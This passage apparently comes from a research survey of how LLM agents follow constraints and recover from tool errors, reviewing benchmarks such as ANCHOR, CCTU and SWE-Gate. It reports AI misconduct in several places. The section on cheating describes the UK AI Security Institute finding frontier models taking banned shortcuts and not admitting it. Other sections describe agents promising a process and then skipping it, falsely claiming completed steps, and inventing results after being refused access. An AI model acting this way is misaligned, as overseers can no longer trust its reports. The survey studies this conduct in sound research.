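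CCTU offers a rough check on this calculation. DeepSeek-V3.2 avoided violations in 13.17 per cent of cases and corrected 52.77 per cent of its errors with thinking on. If both figures hold in that mode, its SR should be about three times its PSR under the formula, regardless of its skill at solving tasks. The actual ratio was 2.0. Repair added less than it would have if errors were independent, perhaps because violations clustered together, used up calls or happened mostly on harder tasks.

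### Self-correction as a two-state process

Published models of self-correction mostly describe a single answer that a model revises over several rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, treat the answer as either right or wrong. The Confidence Level (CL) is the chance that a right answer stays right after a round, and the Critique Score (CS) is the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Accuracy after round *t* is then

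Accₜ = CL × Accₜ₋₁ + CS × (1 − Accₜ₋₁)

and over many rounds it approaches a ceiling of CS/(1 − CL + CS). With a CL of 0.95 and a CS of 0.30, the ceiling is 86 per cent. A model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy rises to 69 after one round, while one that starts at 95 falls to 92.

The ceiling doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so enough rounds of revision would fully make up for a bad first answer but also erase the benefit of a good one. Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models and eight datasets, using one round of revision to predict the next several. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0 to 100 per cent, the model ended up at the same level each time. When a perfect checker stopped revision as soon as an answer was right, CL became 1 and accuracy approached 100 per cent.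 The tests covered only unaided revision, and the model saw just the previous answer in each round, whereas an agent's prompt contains its whole history.

The formula for A and B leaves out the harm that CL captures. If an agent also spoils a fraction *h* of the points where it had followed the constraint, the residual becomes *v*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *v*)*h*. An *h* of just 0.01 lowers eventual success from 0.49 to about 0.40 for both agents. A validator should keep *h* low because it gives the agent no reason to change a correct step.

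Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, derive the rule that another round of revision is worthwhile when the correction rate divided by the rate of new errors exceeds Acc/(1 − Acc), where Acc is the current accuracy. Reitich (2026) reaches the same rule in *Correction and Corruption* and calculates that the correction rate must be more than 3 times the rate of new errors at 75 per cent accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95 per cent. Without reliable feedback, self-refinement can therefore go from helping little to lowering accuracy.

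*MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states and calls them a deliberate simplification. Reitich's experiments show that the rates can vary so much between setups that an *r* measured in one may be badly wrong in another. Given a worked solution by Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers to arithmetic problems but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 and spoiled 10 of 173. In another test, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own working programs and broke 28 of them; with extra material from Mistral in the prompt, it broke 100.

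Wang and colleagues describe a whole run with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 0.03 chance of picking up an error at each step, and an error has a 0.05 chance per step of becoming permanent. Raising the chance of repair per step from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 0.1 to 0.6. The simpler formula gives nearly the same answer when the chance of repair is 0.25. In that case, 0.25/0.30 = 83 per cent of errors are repaired before they become permanent, which leaves a 0.005 chance per step of an error that is never repaired and a success rate of 0.61 over 100 steps.

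### Expected Recovery Regret

Expected Recovery Regret (ERR), introduced by Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, includes the cost of repair, which the two-state models leave out. It applies to agents whose tool calls fail because of disturbances such as malformed responses. A step adds 1 to the agent's loss if it ends in an unresolved failure, plus a charge for the tokens used, and later steps count for less. ERR is the expected difference between the agent's total loss and that of the best possible recovery policy under the same disturbances:

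ERR = E[loss of the agent − loss of the best policy]

Since nobody knows the best policy, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu predict ERR from an Efficiency Score (ES), which is the success rate marked down for cost:

ES = success rate/(1 + 0.5 × cost)

predicted ERR = 10 × (1 − ES)

The cost is a run's token use as a share of the highest observed. The test of the prediction covered four tool-use benchmarks, four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and several recovery methods, with 200 runs per combination. For an agent with no recovery method, the predicted value was 6.88 and the observed value was 7.17. For the best method, which succeeded in 94.7 per cent of runs, the predicted value was 1.86 and the observed value was 1.87.

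Vuddanti and Chittiprolu calculated the observed values using the best method they had tested in place of the best possible policy, and they accept that this shared reference may explain part of the close fit. By that definition, the best method should have a regret of about zero, so the reported 1.87 is hard to explain. The prediction failed when they made costs vary widely, and they don't expect it to hold over long periods if repairs leave lasting changes.

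ERR also has no counterpart to *v*. The disturbances come from outside the agent, so it gets no credit for avoiding errors of its own, and its score can't show how far a given amount of repair would make up for weaker instruction following.

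## Why agents break constraints they were given

The calculation used a single number, *v*, for an agent's chance of breaking a constraint, but in practice that chance depends heavily on the constraint. The clinic's agent has to keep count of its calls and check authorization before it reads a file. The clinic might also ask it to drop a habit, such as ending every reply with an offer of further help. An agent can fail at each of these for a different reason.

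### How often coding agents comply

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how often models follow the constraints they are given. It used 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, with an average of 11.9 constraints each. The best model followed every constraint in only 27.2 per cent of the instructions. Constraints that applied only under some condition were especially hard. OpenAI's o1-mini met 37.5 per cent of these, compared with 59.8 per cent of the constraints stated plainly. But the test scored one response per instruction, so it didn't measure whether agents keep following constraints over a whole run.

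*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that scores whole runs. In each of its 358 tasks, drawn from 23 software repositories, the agent has to resolve a real issue, and tests check whether the fix works. A language model wrote constraints of the kinds that developers impose in practice, such as leaving a public interface unchanged, reproducing a bug before fixing it or listing the commands that the agent ran. The tasks contain 2,836 single constraints, about eight each. Another 600 items check relations between constraints, for example whether the agent took two steps in the required order.

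Zhu and colleagues tested ten models in two scaffolds, Cline and OpenCode, which are the programs that surround the model in the agent loop. Nine models ran in both and Claude Opus 4.8 only in Cline, which makes 19 configurations. Short programs checked what they could, such as which files had changed, and a language model judged the rest from the code and the trajectory. These are the results in Cline, in per cent:

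| Model | Tasks completed, no constraints | Tasks completed, with constraints | Single constraints met | Relations met | Tasks with every item passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3 | 43.6 | 70.1 | 63.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5 | 36.9 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.9 | 37.7 | 64.1 | 57.5 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.9 | 33.8 | 61.2 | 57.0 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 61.4 | 56.7 | 5.6 |
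| GPT-5.4-Mini | 23.1 | 22.3 | 32.4 | 23.5 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 32.7 | 31.0 | 59.4 | 57.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 24.9 | 22.7 | 50.4 | 39.2 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.6 | 23.5 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 29.3 | 32.1 | 45.9 | 40.8 | 2.2 |

Opus 4.8 completed 43.6 per cent of the tasks but passed every checklist item in only 19.0 per cent. So in at least 24.6 per cent of tasks, it produced a working fix but failed at least one item.

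Adding the constraints raised task completion by only 0.7 points on average across the 14 configurations in the main comparison, with individual changes between −4.1 and +4.5. This doesn't show that following the constraints has no effect on completion, because an agent that ignores a constraint isn't hindered by it.

Successful runs were also only slightly more likely than failed ones to comply fully, by an average of 1.74 points among the nine models that ran in both scaffolds. This fits the earlier formula, which treats the agent's skill *s* and its chance of avoiding violations as independent and multiplies them. However, configurations that completed more tasks also passed more checklist items (rank correlation 0.91).

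The scaffold can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5 per cent of all items in OpenCode but 30.8 per cent in Cline, so *v* describes a model in a particular scaffold.

### Why the all-item score is harsh

The average task in ANCHOR has 9.6 items, and an agent that misses one fails the whole task. A line missing from the final report counts as much as a broken interface. Some tasks also deliberately include conflicting constraints and state which has priority. An agent that correctly breaks the lower-priority constraint passes the relation item, but it still fails the task because the broken constraint counts as a miss.

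Faulty constraints probably lower the score further. Five senior engineers examined the constraints of 50 tasks and judged 94 per cent of the constraints feasible, meaning an agent could meet them without failing the task. If the other 6 per cent were spread randomly, about four tasks in ten would contain at least one. They may well be concentrated in fewer tasks, but a perfect score is almost certainly impossible.

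The judge is fairly reliable. Zhu and colleagues had five engineers mark 480 items, and the judge agreed with the majority on 89.4 per cent of them. Its kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78, compared with 0.83 among the engineers. It was only 0.69 on items about order and priority. Most disagreements occurred because the judge was too lenient. It accepted half-fulfilled requirements and steps in the wrong order, and sometimes accepted the agent's false claim to have done something. The true scores for order and reporting are therefore probably a little lower than the published ones.

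### How failures add up

Opus 4.8 passed 69.0 per cent of all items, and it passed every item in 19.0 per cent of tasks. If its failures were independent, it would have passed every item in only about 3 per cent of average-sized tasks, so the failures must have clustered in some tasks.

Vasileva (2026) studied this accumulation more directly in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, using single responses without tools. A program generated about 4,500 prompts, each asking for a short text that met one to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. One prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter *e* and with no word longer than eight letters. The program discarded contradictory combinations, except in a set of deliberately impossible prompts, and kept each type of constraint equally strict however many a prompt contained.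 Fifteen models answered the prompts, and a separate checker for each type of constraint decided whether they had complied, so the results don't depend on a language model as judge.

With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7 per cent of the time. Each further constraint made the others slightly harder to keep. For *k* constraints,

pass rate per constraint = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 points. The chance of meeting every constraint fell much faster. At eight constraints, the models met 40.7 per cent of the individual constraints but met all eight in 5.7 per cent of responses. The chance of meeting them all fell below one half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

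Vasileva argues that failures are nearly independent, so small chances of failure add up. Across 601 pairs of constraint types, the average correlation between failures was only 0.067. The most strongly correlated pairs depended on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. These results are good evidence that constraints seldom interfere with each other.

Independence explains the steepness of the fall better than the level of success, which would have been far lower if failures were strictly independent. Raising 40.7 per cent to the eighth power gives 0.08 per cent, but the actual rate was 5.7 per cent. The gap arises partly because the averages mix strong models with weak ones and easy prompts with hard ones. Failures also occur together when a model refuses to answer, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did on about half of the solvable prompts they failed.

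Vasileva also tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking a model to plan first made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its own text in a second pass raised full success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. Five fresh attempts helped more, but the gain was only about two-fifths of what it would have been if the attempts were independent, because models tended to fail the same prompts again. The earlier estimate of how much three attempts would help agent B was based on independent attempts, so it is probably too optimistic.

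A similar fall occurs in conversations. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which users stated format constraints at different points, and scored the final reply. Average success fell from 33.4 per cent with one constraint to 20.5 with two and 12.5 with three. The pass rate for individual constraints stayed roughly level, so the whole decline in this test came from having to satisfy several at once.

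Few of the violations seem to have come from forgetting. Conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten turns, and models followed constraints from the first turn as often as recent ones. Agents can run for far more than ten turns, though, and Xu and colleagues cite another benchmark in which accuracy fell over conversations of 50 turns.

### Order and process

In ANCHOR, agents did worst on constraints about how they worked and what they reported. Averaged over the 14 main configurations, they met 41.0 per cent of the constraints on reporting and 50.1 per cent of those on workflow, but 66.6 per cent of those on the scope of their changes. They had particular trouble with order, passing 58.1 per cent of the relation items that required two things together but 46.7 per cent of those that also required them in sequence.

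Part of the explanation may be that an agent has more chances to correct a breach of scope than a breach of order. If it edits a file it should have left alone, it can restore the file before it finishes, and a check of the final code will find nothing wrong. But if it fixes a bug before reproducing it, the trajectory will show the wrong order whatever it does next. This can't explain the low score for reporting, though, since an agent can correct its report until it sends it.

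A language model also sorted 20,726 of the failures by apparent cause. It attributed 38.2 per cent to constraints the agent had not noticed, 21.9 per cent to constraints the agent had given low priority and only 5.2 per cent to a lack of ability. Zhu and colleagues treat these labels as hypotheses, because the model inferred them from the judge's reasoning and had no access to the agent's internal state.

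Agents also sometimes promise to follow a process and then do something else. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gave six models 50 files to check and compared their replies with the log of their tool calls. In each of ten default sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files one by one and then didn't. None of the six models complied in any of the 60 default sessions.

This result is less damning than it looks, because the default instruction was only "check these files". When Shin explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90 per cent of the time, although GPT-4o stayed at zero and Llama 3.3 70B at 10 per cent. Removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised average compliance from 0 to 74.7 per cent.

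A tempting shortcut does not fully explain why agents break constraints. In another task, the models had to scan a file for personal data and mask it before analysing the file. They had no batch tool, yet they complied in only 4 per cent of sessions. When the task was to record a reason for each decision, they complied in 97 per cent.

Shin attributes this contrast to training that rewards what a model writes, such as a reason, but not what it does, such as a masking step. The proof shows that this reward does not favor a compliant agent over a non-compliant one, which is weaker than Shin's claim that the gap is inevitable. The argument also stops applying once the reward depends on the tool calls themselves.

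Under the default wording, a single correcting message produced compliance in all 30 sessions. But someone has to notice the violation first, which is hard to do from the replies alone. When nine people read only the replies, their majority vote identified none of 15 compliant sessions. A clinic manager who never opened the log would have the same difficulty.

### Limits that need counting

Vasileva's checkers also gave partial credit, which helps to separate constraints a model misunderstood from those it understood but failed to keep. On a constraint about unique words, responses earned 78.6 per cent of the credit on average but passed outright only 28.4 per cent of the time. For a constraint that required certain words, the gap between average credit and pass rate was 2.1 points. Pass rates tended to fall fastest on constraints with wide gaps as other constraints were added. Pass rates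 on structural constraints, such as an exact number of sentences, fell from their initial level twice as fast as those on constraints about particular words or letters.

Agents can also have trouble with running totals. In CCTU, the resource constraint that models broke most was the cap on total tool calls. But *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks and found that, of six families of rules, models complied most with quantitative limits, at 82.6 per cent. They complied least with rules on the form of the output, at 70.9 per cent.

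The difference may lie in when the agent has to count. A coding agent can count the lines of a finished file with a command and shorten the file if it is too long. To stay within a cap on tool calls, the agent must keep a correct count at every step, and it can't take back a call that exceeds the cap. A scaffold that displayed the number of calls left would remove much of this problem without changing the model.

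### Habits and the place of an instruction

When an agent obeys a rule, it may only be doing what it would have done anyway. To identify rules that went against models' default behaviour, Huang and colleagues reran tasks without the rule for some rules and observed what nine models did. They labelled the rest by other means, including human judgement. All 12 models followed rules less often when they went against the default. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, followed 85.9 per cent of all rules but 78.6 per cent of those.

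Compliance with rules that go against the agent's default behavior was on average 5.81 points lower than overall compliance. This understates the effect of habit, because those rules account for about half of the verdicts in the overall figure. Compliance with them was about 12 points lower than with the other rules.

The exact figures are not very reliable, because a language model took part in 86.8 per cent of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a different model, the two agreed on only 62.1 per cent of 116 cases. The effect of habit is probably still real, since the drop was even larger, 13.09 points, among the verdicts that programs reached alone.

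In 77.1 per cent of the failures, the agent omitted something a rule required or did too little of it. This share is high mainly because most of the rules demand an action. Agents broke such rules only slightly more often than prohibitions and upper limits (23.8 against 20.8 per cent). A validator that only blocks forbidden calls cannot repair an omission, because there is no call to block.

In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues gave nine older models contradictory rules in different places and recorded which ones they followed. Rules in the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's message tied for first place, followed by those in tool descriptions and then those in descriptions of reusable skills. The experiment used only four pairs of conflicting rules, and it did not measure how often agents follow a rule that nothing contradicts. Shin tested instructions without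 such conflicts and found a similar weakness in the tool layer, where compliance was 26 per cent, against 55 per cent in the comparison. On this evidence, the clinic should put its authorization rule in the system prompt and not rely on the description of `read_record`.

### What stating a constraint changes

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of stating a constraint by running the same tasks with and without it. The 303 repair tasks come from 75 Python repositories, and the constraints are adapted from maintainers' code review comments. In one task, the program silently accepts unsupported data types. The repair has to make it raise an error, and the constraint is that the error message must name the unsupported type. Separate tests check the repair and the constraint, and every task has a reference solution that passes both.

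| Model | Working repair, constraint omitted | Working repair, constraint stated | Repair and constraint, omitted | Repair and constraint, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 41.3 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 66.7 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 | 61.7 | 36.3 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

GPT-5.5's rate of repairs that both worked and met the constraint rose from 41.3 to 52.8 per cent when the prompt stated the constraint. Among its working repairs, 70.5 per cent met the constraint when it was stated, but 54.6 per cent did when it wasn't, so most of the apparent compliance could be coincidence. Across the four models, 221 of 644 working repairs still broke a constraint that was in the prompt.

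Telling GPT-5.4-mini the constraint also lowered its rate of working repairs by almost ten points, which offset most of the benefit. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement makes the repair more complex and steers agents away from simpler fixes. They ran each model only once per task and condition, so the size of the loss is uncertain. If their explanation is right, ANCHOR may have found almost no loss partly because many of its constraints concern the agent's procedure rather than the fix itself.

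### Cheating and ordinary lapses

Cheating differs from missing a format rule because breaking the rule helps the agent reach its goal. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a similar definition in tests where models look for a hidden piece of text within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute counts as cheating any action that is out of scope or explicitly banned and that serves as a shortcut to the goal. An agent gains nothing by forgetting the full stop at the end of its answer, so its rate of cheating doesn't indicate how often it makes such mistakes.

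Greater capability also seems to help less with cheating than with compliance. In ANCHOR, agents that completed more tasks generally complied better. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no such link between capability and cheating, and that the institute's researchers blame training and alignment methods. According to The Next Web, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent of the same number.

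Agents are also less likely to correct a violation that helps them finish the task. When CCTU's validator reports a missing full stop, the agent has every reason to add it, but a successful shortcut may produce no error message and makes the task appear finished. Asking the agent afterwards is unreliable, because the models that the AI Security Institute questioned did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. Clearer instructions could prevent those cases, but they would do little to stop an agent that understands a rule and breaks it to finish the task.

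## How agents detect errors and repair them from feedback

To repair an error, an agent has to notice it, find its cause, choose a response and carry it out. It can fail at any of these steps, even when the error message is accurate. In the clinic's failed run, the agent noticed the error but misjudged its cause.

An agent usually chooses between three responses to an error. It should repeat the same call if a server was briefly overloaded, change the call if an argument was wrong, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

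### Separate scores for separate steps

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CRITICTOOL*, scored several of these steps individually. They took correct tool-use trajectories from existing benchmarks, cut each one off at a random point and planted errors in many of the final calls. When the error was the model's own, the model had to detect it, name its type and produce the right call. When the environment had failed, for example because of a timeout, it had to retry a few times and then either move on to the next sub-task or ask the user for guidance. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

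| Step | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting its own error | 78.71 | 81.59 | 83.77 |
| Naming the type of error | 69.70 | 55.70 | 68.09 |
| Correcting the tool | 86.05 | 84.89 | 78.26 |
| Correcting the arguments | 80.25 | 77.63 | 69.11 |
| Retrying after an environment failure | 20.99 | 38.22 | 50.94 |
| Breaking off repeated retries | 92.08 | 56.27 | 73.58 |

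All three models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but their uneven strengths are still informative. The small Llama model detected errors at least as well as GPT-4o but was worse at correcting them. GPT-4o rarely got stuck in a loop, but it also rarely retried when a temporary failure called for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often misnamed the type of error but still chose the right tool, so a model can sometimes fix a mistake without an explicit diagnosis, perhaps by redoing the step.

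Models notice an error more easily when the tool returns an error message. An agent normally gets one if it calls a tool that does not exist or leaves out a required argument. If it picks the wrong tool but supplies valid arguments, the tool runs normally and the error is silent. Huang and colleagues found that models reflected on their mistakes more successfully when there was an explicit signal. After silent errors, they often continued as if no error had occurred. Weaker models also flagged correct steps as errors, so rechecking can do harm.

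### Missing an error in one's own output

A model may overlook an error that it is perfectly able to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy:

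blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply)/(accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 per cent of cases when the error comes from the user, but in 20 per cent when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75 per cent. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the errors are identical.

The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without a reasoning mode. It appeared in trivial sums as well as long mathematical solutions. Reasoning models had almost none.

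Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7 to 86.8 per cent, slightly above the 84.3 per cent it reached with thinking on. "Wait" contains no information about what is wrong, so the models must already have been able to make these corrections. Tsui suggests that models learn during pre-training to associate such words with a change of mind. The fine-tuning data for ordinary chat models contain few examples of this, since a typical answer has no "wait", "but" or "however".

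Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test doesn't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. This result is therefore not enough evidence that an agent's builder can safely add the word after every step.

The size of the blind spot in ordinary use is also uncertain, because the experimenter planted the errors. When Tsui instead used mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them after seeing them in a user's message. That is a lower bound on the errors they could have caught, but it is far below 64.5 per cent. The two versions of the test also differ in turn structure as well as apparent authorship, because the model starts a new turn only when it is answering a user. An agent starts a new turn after every tool result, which may make its blind spot smaller, but after a silent error the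 result contains nothing to prompt the agent to look back.

### Failing to use good feedback

Noticing an error is often not enough to fix it. In SecondChance, for example, being told only that something had gone wrong barely improved recovery. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models can fall short even with much better help. After a solver model attempted a problem, GPT-4.1 mini explained what was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer and, for some datasets, the full worked solution, but a filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver could then try again up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and their feedback in the prompt.

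Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on nine datasets. They compared each model's accuracy with a target, the accuracy it would have reached if it had used all the feedback successfully. Every model fell short of the target on every dataset. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 per cent below it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 per cent below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to only a few problems.

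For four of the datasets, another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that Claude 3.7 had not solved after ten attempts. It attributed between 62.8 and 100 per cent of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 96 per cent of the time.

The category is broad, however, and includes both solvers that ignore a correct hint and solvers that try to follow it but can't do the mathematics. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that models ignore feedback. A model could eventually find the right answer just by never repeating a rejected option, but the solvers often returned to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong.

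Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause and mostly ruled out candidates:

- Confidence did not predict which answers a model would fail to correct.
- Models were not consistently worse at revising answers about familiar subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views.
- Problems that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
- Different models got stuck on different questions, so a few peculiar questions were not to blame.

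Making the solver's output more random barely helped. Discarding answers the solver had already tried helped more, but did not close the gap. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from some mixture of how models understand feedback, follow instructions and update their beliefs.

Feedback works better when the fix is simple. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to plant small errors in good answers. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with simulated user feedback and 86.3 per cent without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent with feedback. Gemini 3 Flash may have found the errors more easily because it had planted them.

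A broken constraint usually resembles these planted errors more than a failed competition problem. If a validator names the tool that the agent should have called first, the agent doesn't have to work out the fix. Such violations are therefore probably easier to repair than the shortfall on AIME suggests, although even Opus 4.6 corrected only about two-thirds of its errors in CCTU.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

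Feedback can even make an error more likely to recur. After a failed call, the agent's prompt normally contains both the call and the error message, and language models tend to copy text from their prompts. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each of a fixed set of bad calls, Gumaan compared the probability that the model would write the call before and after the prompt recorded its failure:

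corrective gain = log P(call | prompt before) − log P(call | prompt with the failed call and its error)

The average gain was negative in all six models, which means that the record made them more likely, on average, to repeat a failed call. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the runtime had recorded the call. Most of the effect remained, and Gumaan attributes 83 per cent of the effect to the call's text. More detailed error messages made almost no difference. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the effect.

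In a small test with one model of 0.5 billion parameters and 24 tasks, preventing repetition did not make the agent more successful. With the usual record of failures, 31 per cent of the agent's failed actions were exact repeats of earlier ones, and it solved 42 per cent of the tasks. When Gumaan blocked the agent from writing failed calls again, repeats fell to 8 per cent but the success rate stayed the same. Deleting the failed call from the prompt raised repeats to 80 per cent, because the model always chose its most probable output and so made the same mistake when given the original prompt again.

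The same mechanism may not govern large agents, because the effect was weaker in the larger model within each family. A straight line through the six results would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan explicitly declines to treat it as a prediction. Exact repetition also varied a lot between families. When choosing their most probable output, the three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed call in 27 to 43 per cent of cases, while the other three did so in 3 per cent or fewer.

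Larger models do repeat failed calls, whatever the reason. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, examined 6,617 errors by agents that used scientific software, including agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They calculated four measures for each model and report these typical values:

| Measure | What it captures | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The agent responds to the error | 32.9% |
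| Tuning | It refines the arguments | 6.6% |
| Switching | It changes strategy | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | It avoids an identical repeat | 35.7% |

These figures show how common repetition is, but they don't show that the record of the failure caused it.

An agent's chance of acting correctly straight after an error also varied during a run. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 40 per cent at steps 2 and 3, 57 per cent at steps 6 and 7, 9 per cent at steps 8 and 9, and 63 per cent at steps 10 to 12. Such large swings could come from small numbers of errors or a hard stage in the tasks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 29 to 10 per cent and stayed low, so the earlier calculation, which assumes a constant repair rate *r*, would be too optimistic for its longer runs.

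Repeating a failed call is sometimes the right response, such as when the failure is temporary. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of such cases. The main weakness of models this size is more likely to be choosing poorly between retrying and changing the call than a tendency to copy the previous one.

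### The same guidance in a different place

Woo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the position of feedback matters when its content stays the same. For each kind of error, they wrote one sentence of guidance, for example that repeating the call should work after a temporary failure. They placed this sentence after the error in the tool's output or within a note in a user message, and in some versions they also removed the failed call and its result. They then recorded the next action of 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

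Five of the seven models in one group and five of the six in the other chose the right action more often when the guidance came in a new user message after the failed call than when it came in the tool's output.

Removing the failed call strongly affected the Llama models. When no action could fix the error, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95 per cent of cases given the original conversation and no guidance. It stopped in only 2 per cent when the researchers removed the failed call and added a guidance note to the user's earlier request. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, it stopped every time. The other models showed almost no difference on average between the two arrangements of the note, so the best place for it depends on the model.

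Woo and colleagues also cite an experiment that connects these results with Tsui's blind spot. Moving a wrong claim from the model's own reasoning to another role, with the wording unchanged, made models 23 to 93 points more likely to correct it explicitly.

Good placement isn't enough if the guidance is wrong. Woo and colleagues built a program that classified errors automatically and added the matching guidance in a new user message. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, it raised the success rate by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. But it supplied the correct guidance for only 29.8 per cent of those errors. A second program, which was given the type of each error, raised the success rate by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points respectively, even though it put the guidance in the tool's output, where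 guidance generally worked less well. On another benchmark, neither program had a measurable effect.

In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access, and the correct response was to tell the user. Without added guidance, the agent reported the problem in seven of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in five. With the guidance, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented no results.

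### Clear messages or easy errors?

Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, argue that the quality of an error message largely determines whether an agent recovers. They examined 96 runs in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI turned website designs into working code. The agents recovered from 415 of 590 errors, or 70.3 per cent. The rate varied widely by type of error:

| Type of error | Errors | Recovered |
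|---|---|---|
| Build | 11 | 100.0% |
| Syntax | 33 | 90.9% |
| Type | 7 | 85.7% |
| Failed tool call | 419 | 66.3% |
| Configuration | 6 | 16.7% |

Build, syntax and type errors usually come with a structured message from a compiler or similar program, and the agents recovered from 47 of these 51 errors. Configuration errors gave more ambiguous signals, and the agents recovered from one of six (16.7 per cent), but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. Each type of error also has its own type of message, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the message from that of the error. A missing bracket, for example, produces a clear message but is also easy to fix, so agents might recover from it just as often with a vaguer message.

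The comparison between agents also gives little evidence that they recovered because of structured feedback. Claude Code and Gemini CLI received automatic diagnoses when they previewed their work. Codex received only the preview tool's raw output, yet it had the highest recovery rate, at 74.0 per cent.

Experiments that change the feedback message but keep the same tasks are more convincing, though their results conflict. Woo and colleagues cite one in which feedback that listed the permitted alternatives raised the number of repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50. In another, on database queries, the database's raw error messages worked about as well as more carefully prepared feedback. A detailed message probably helps when it contains information the agent could not easily have worked out itself.

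### Recovery and success at the task

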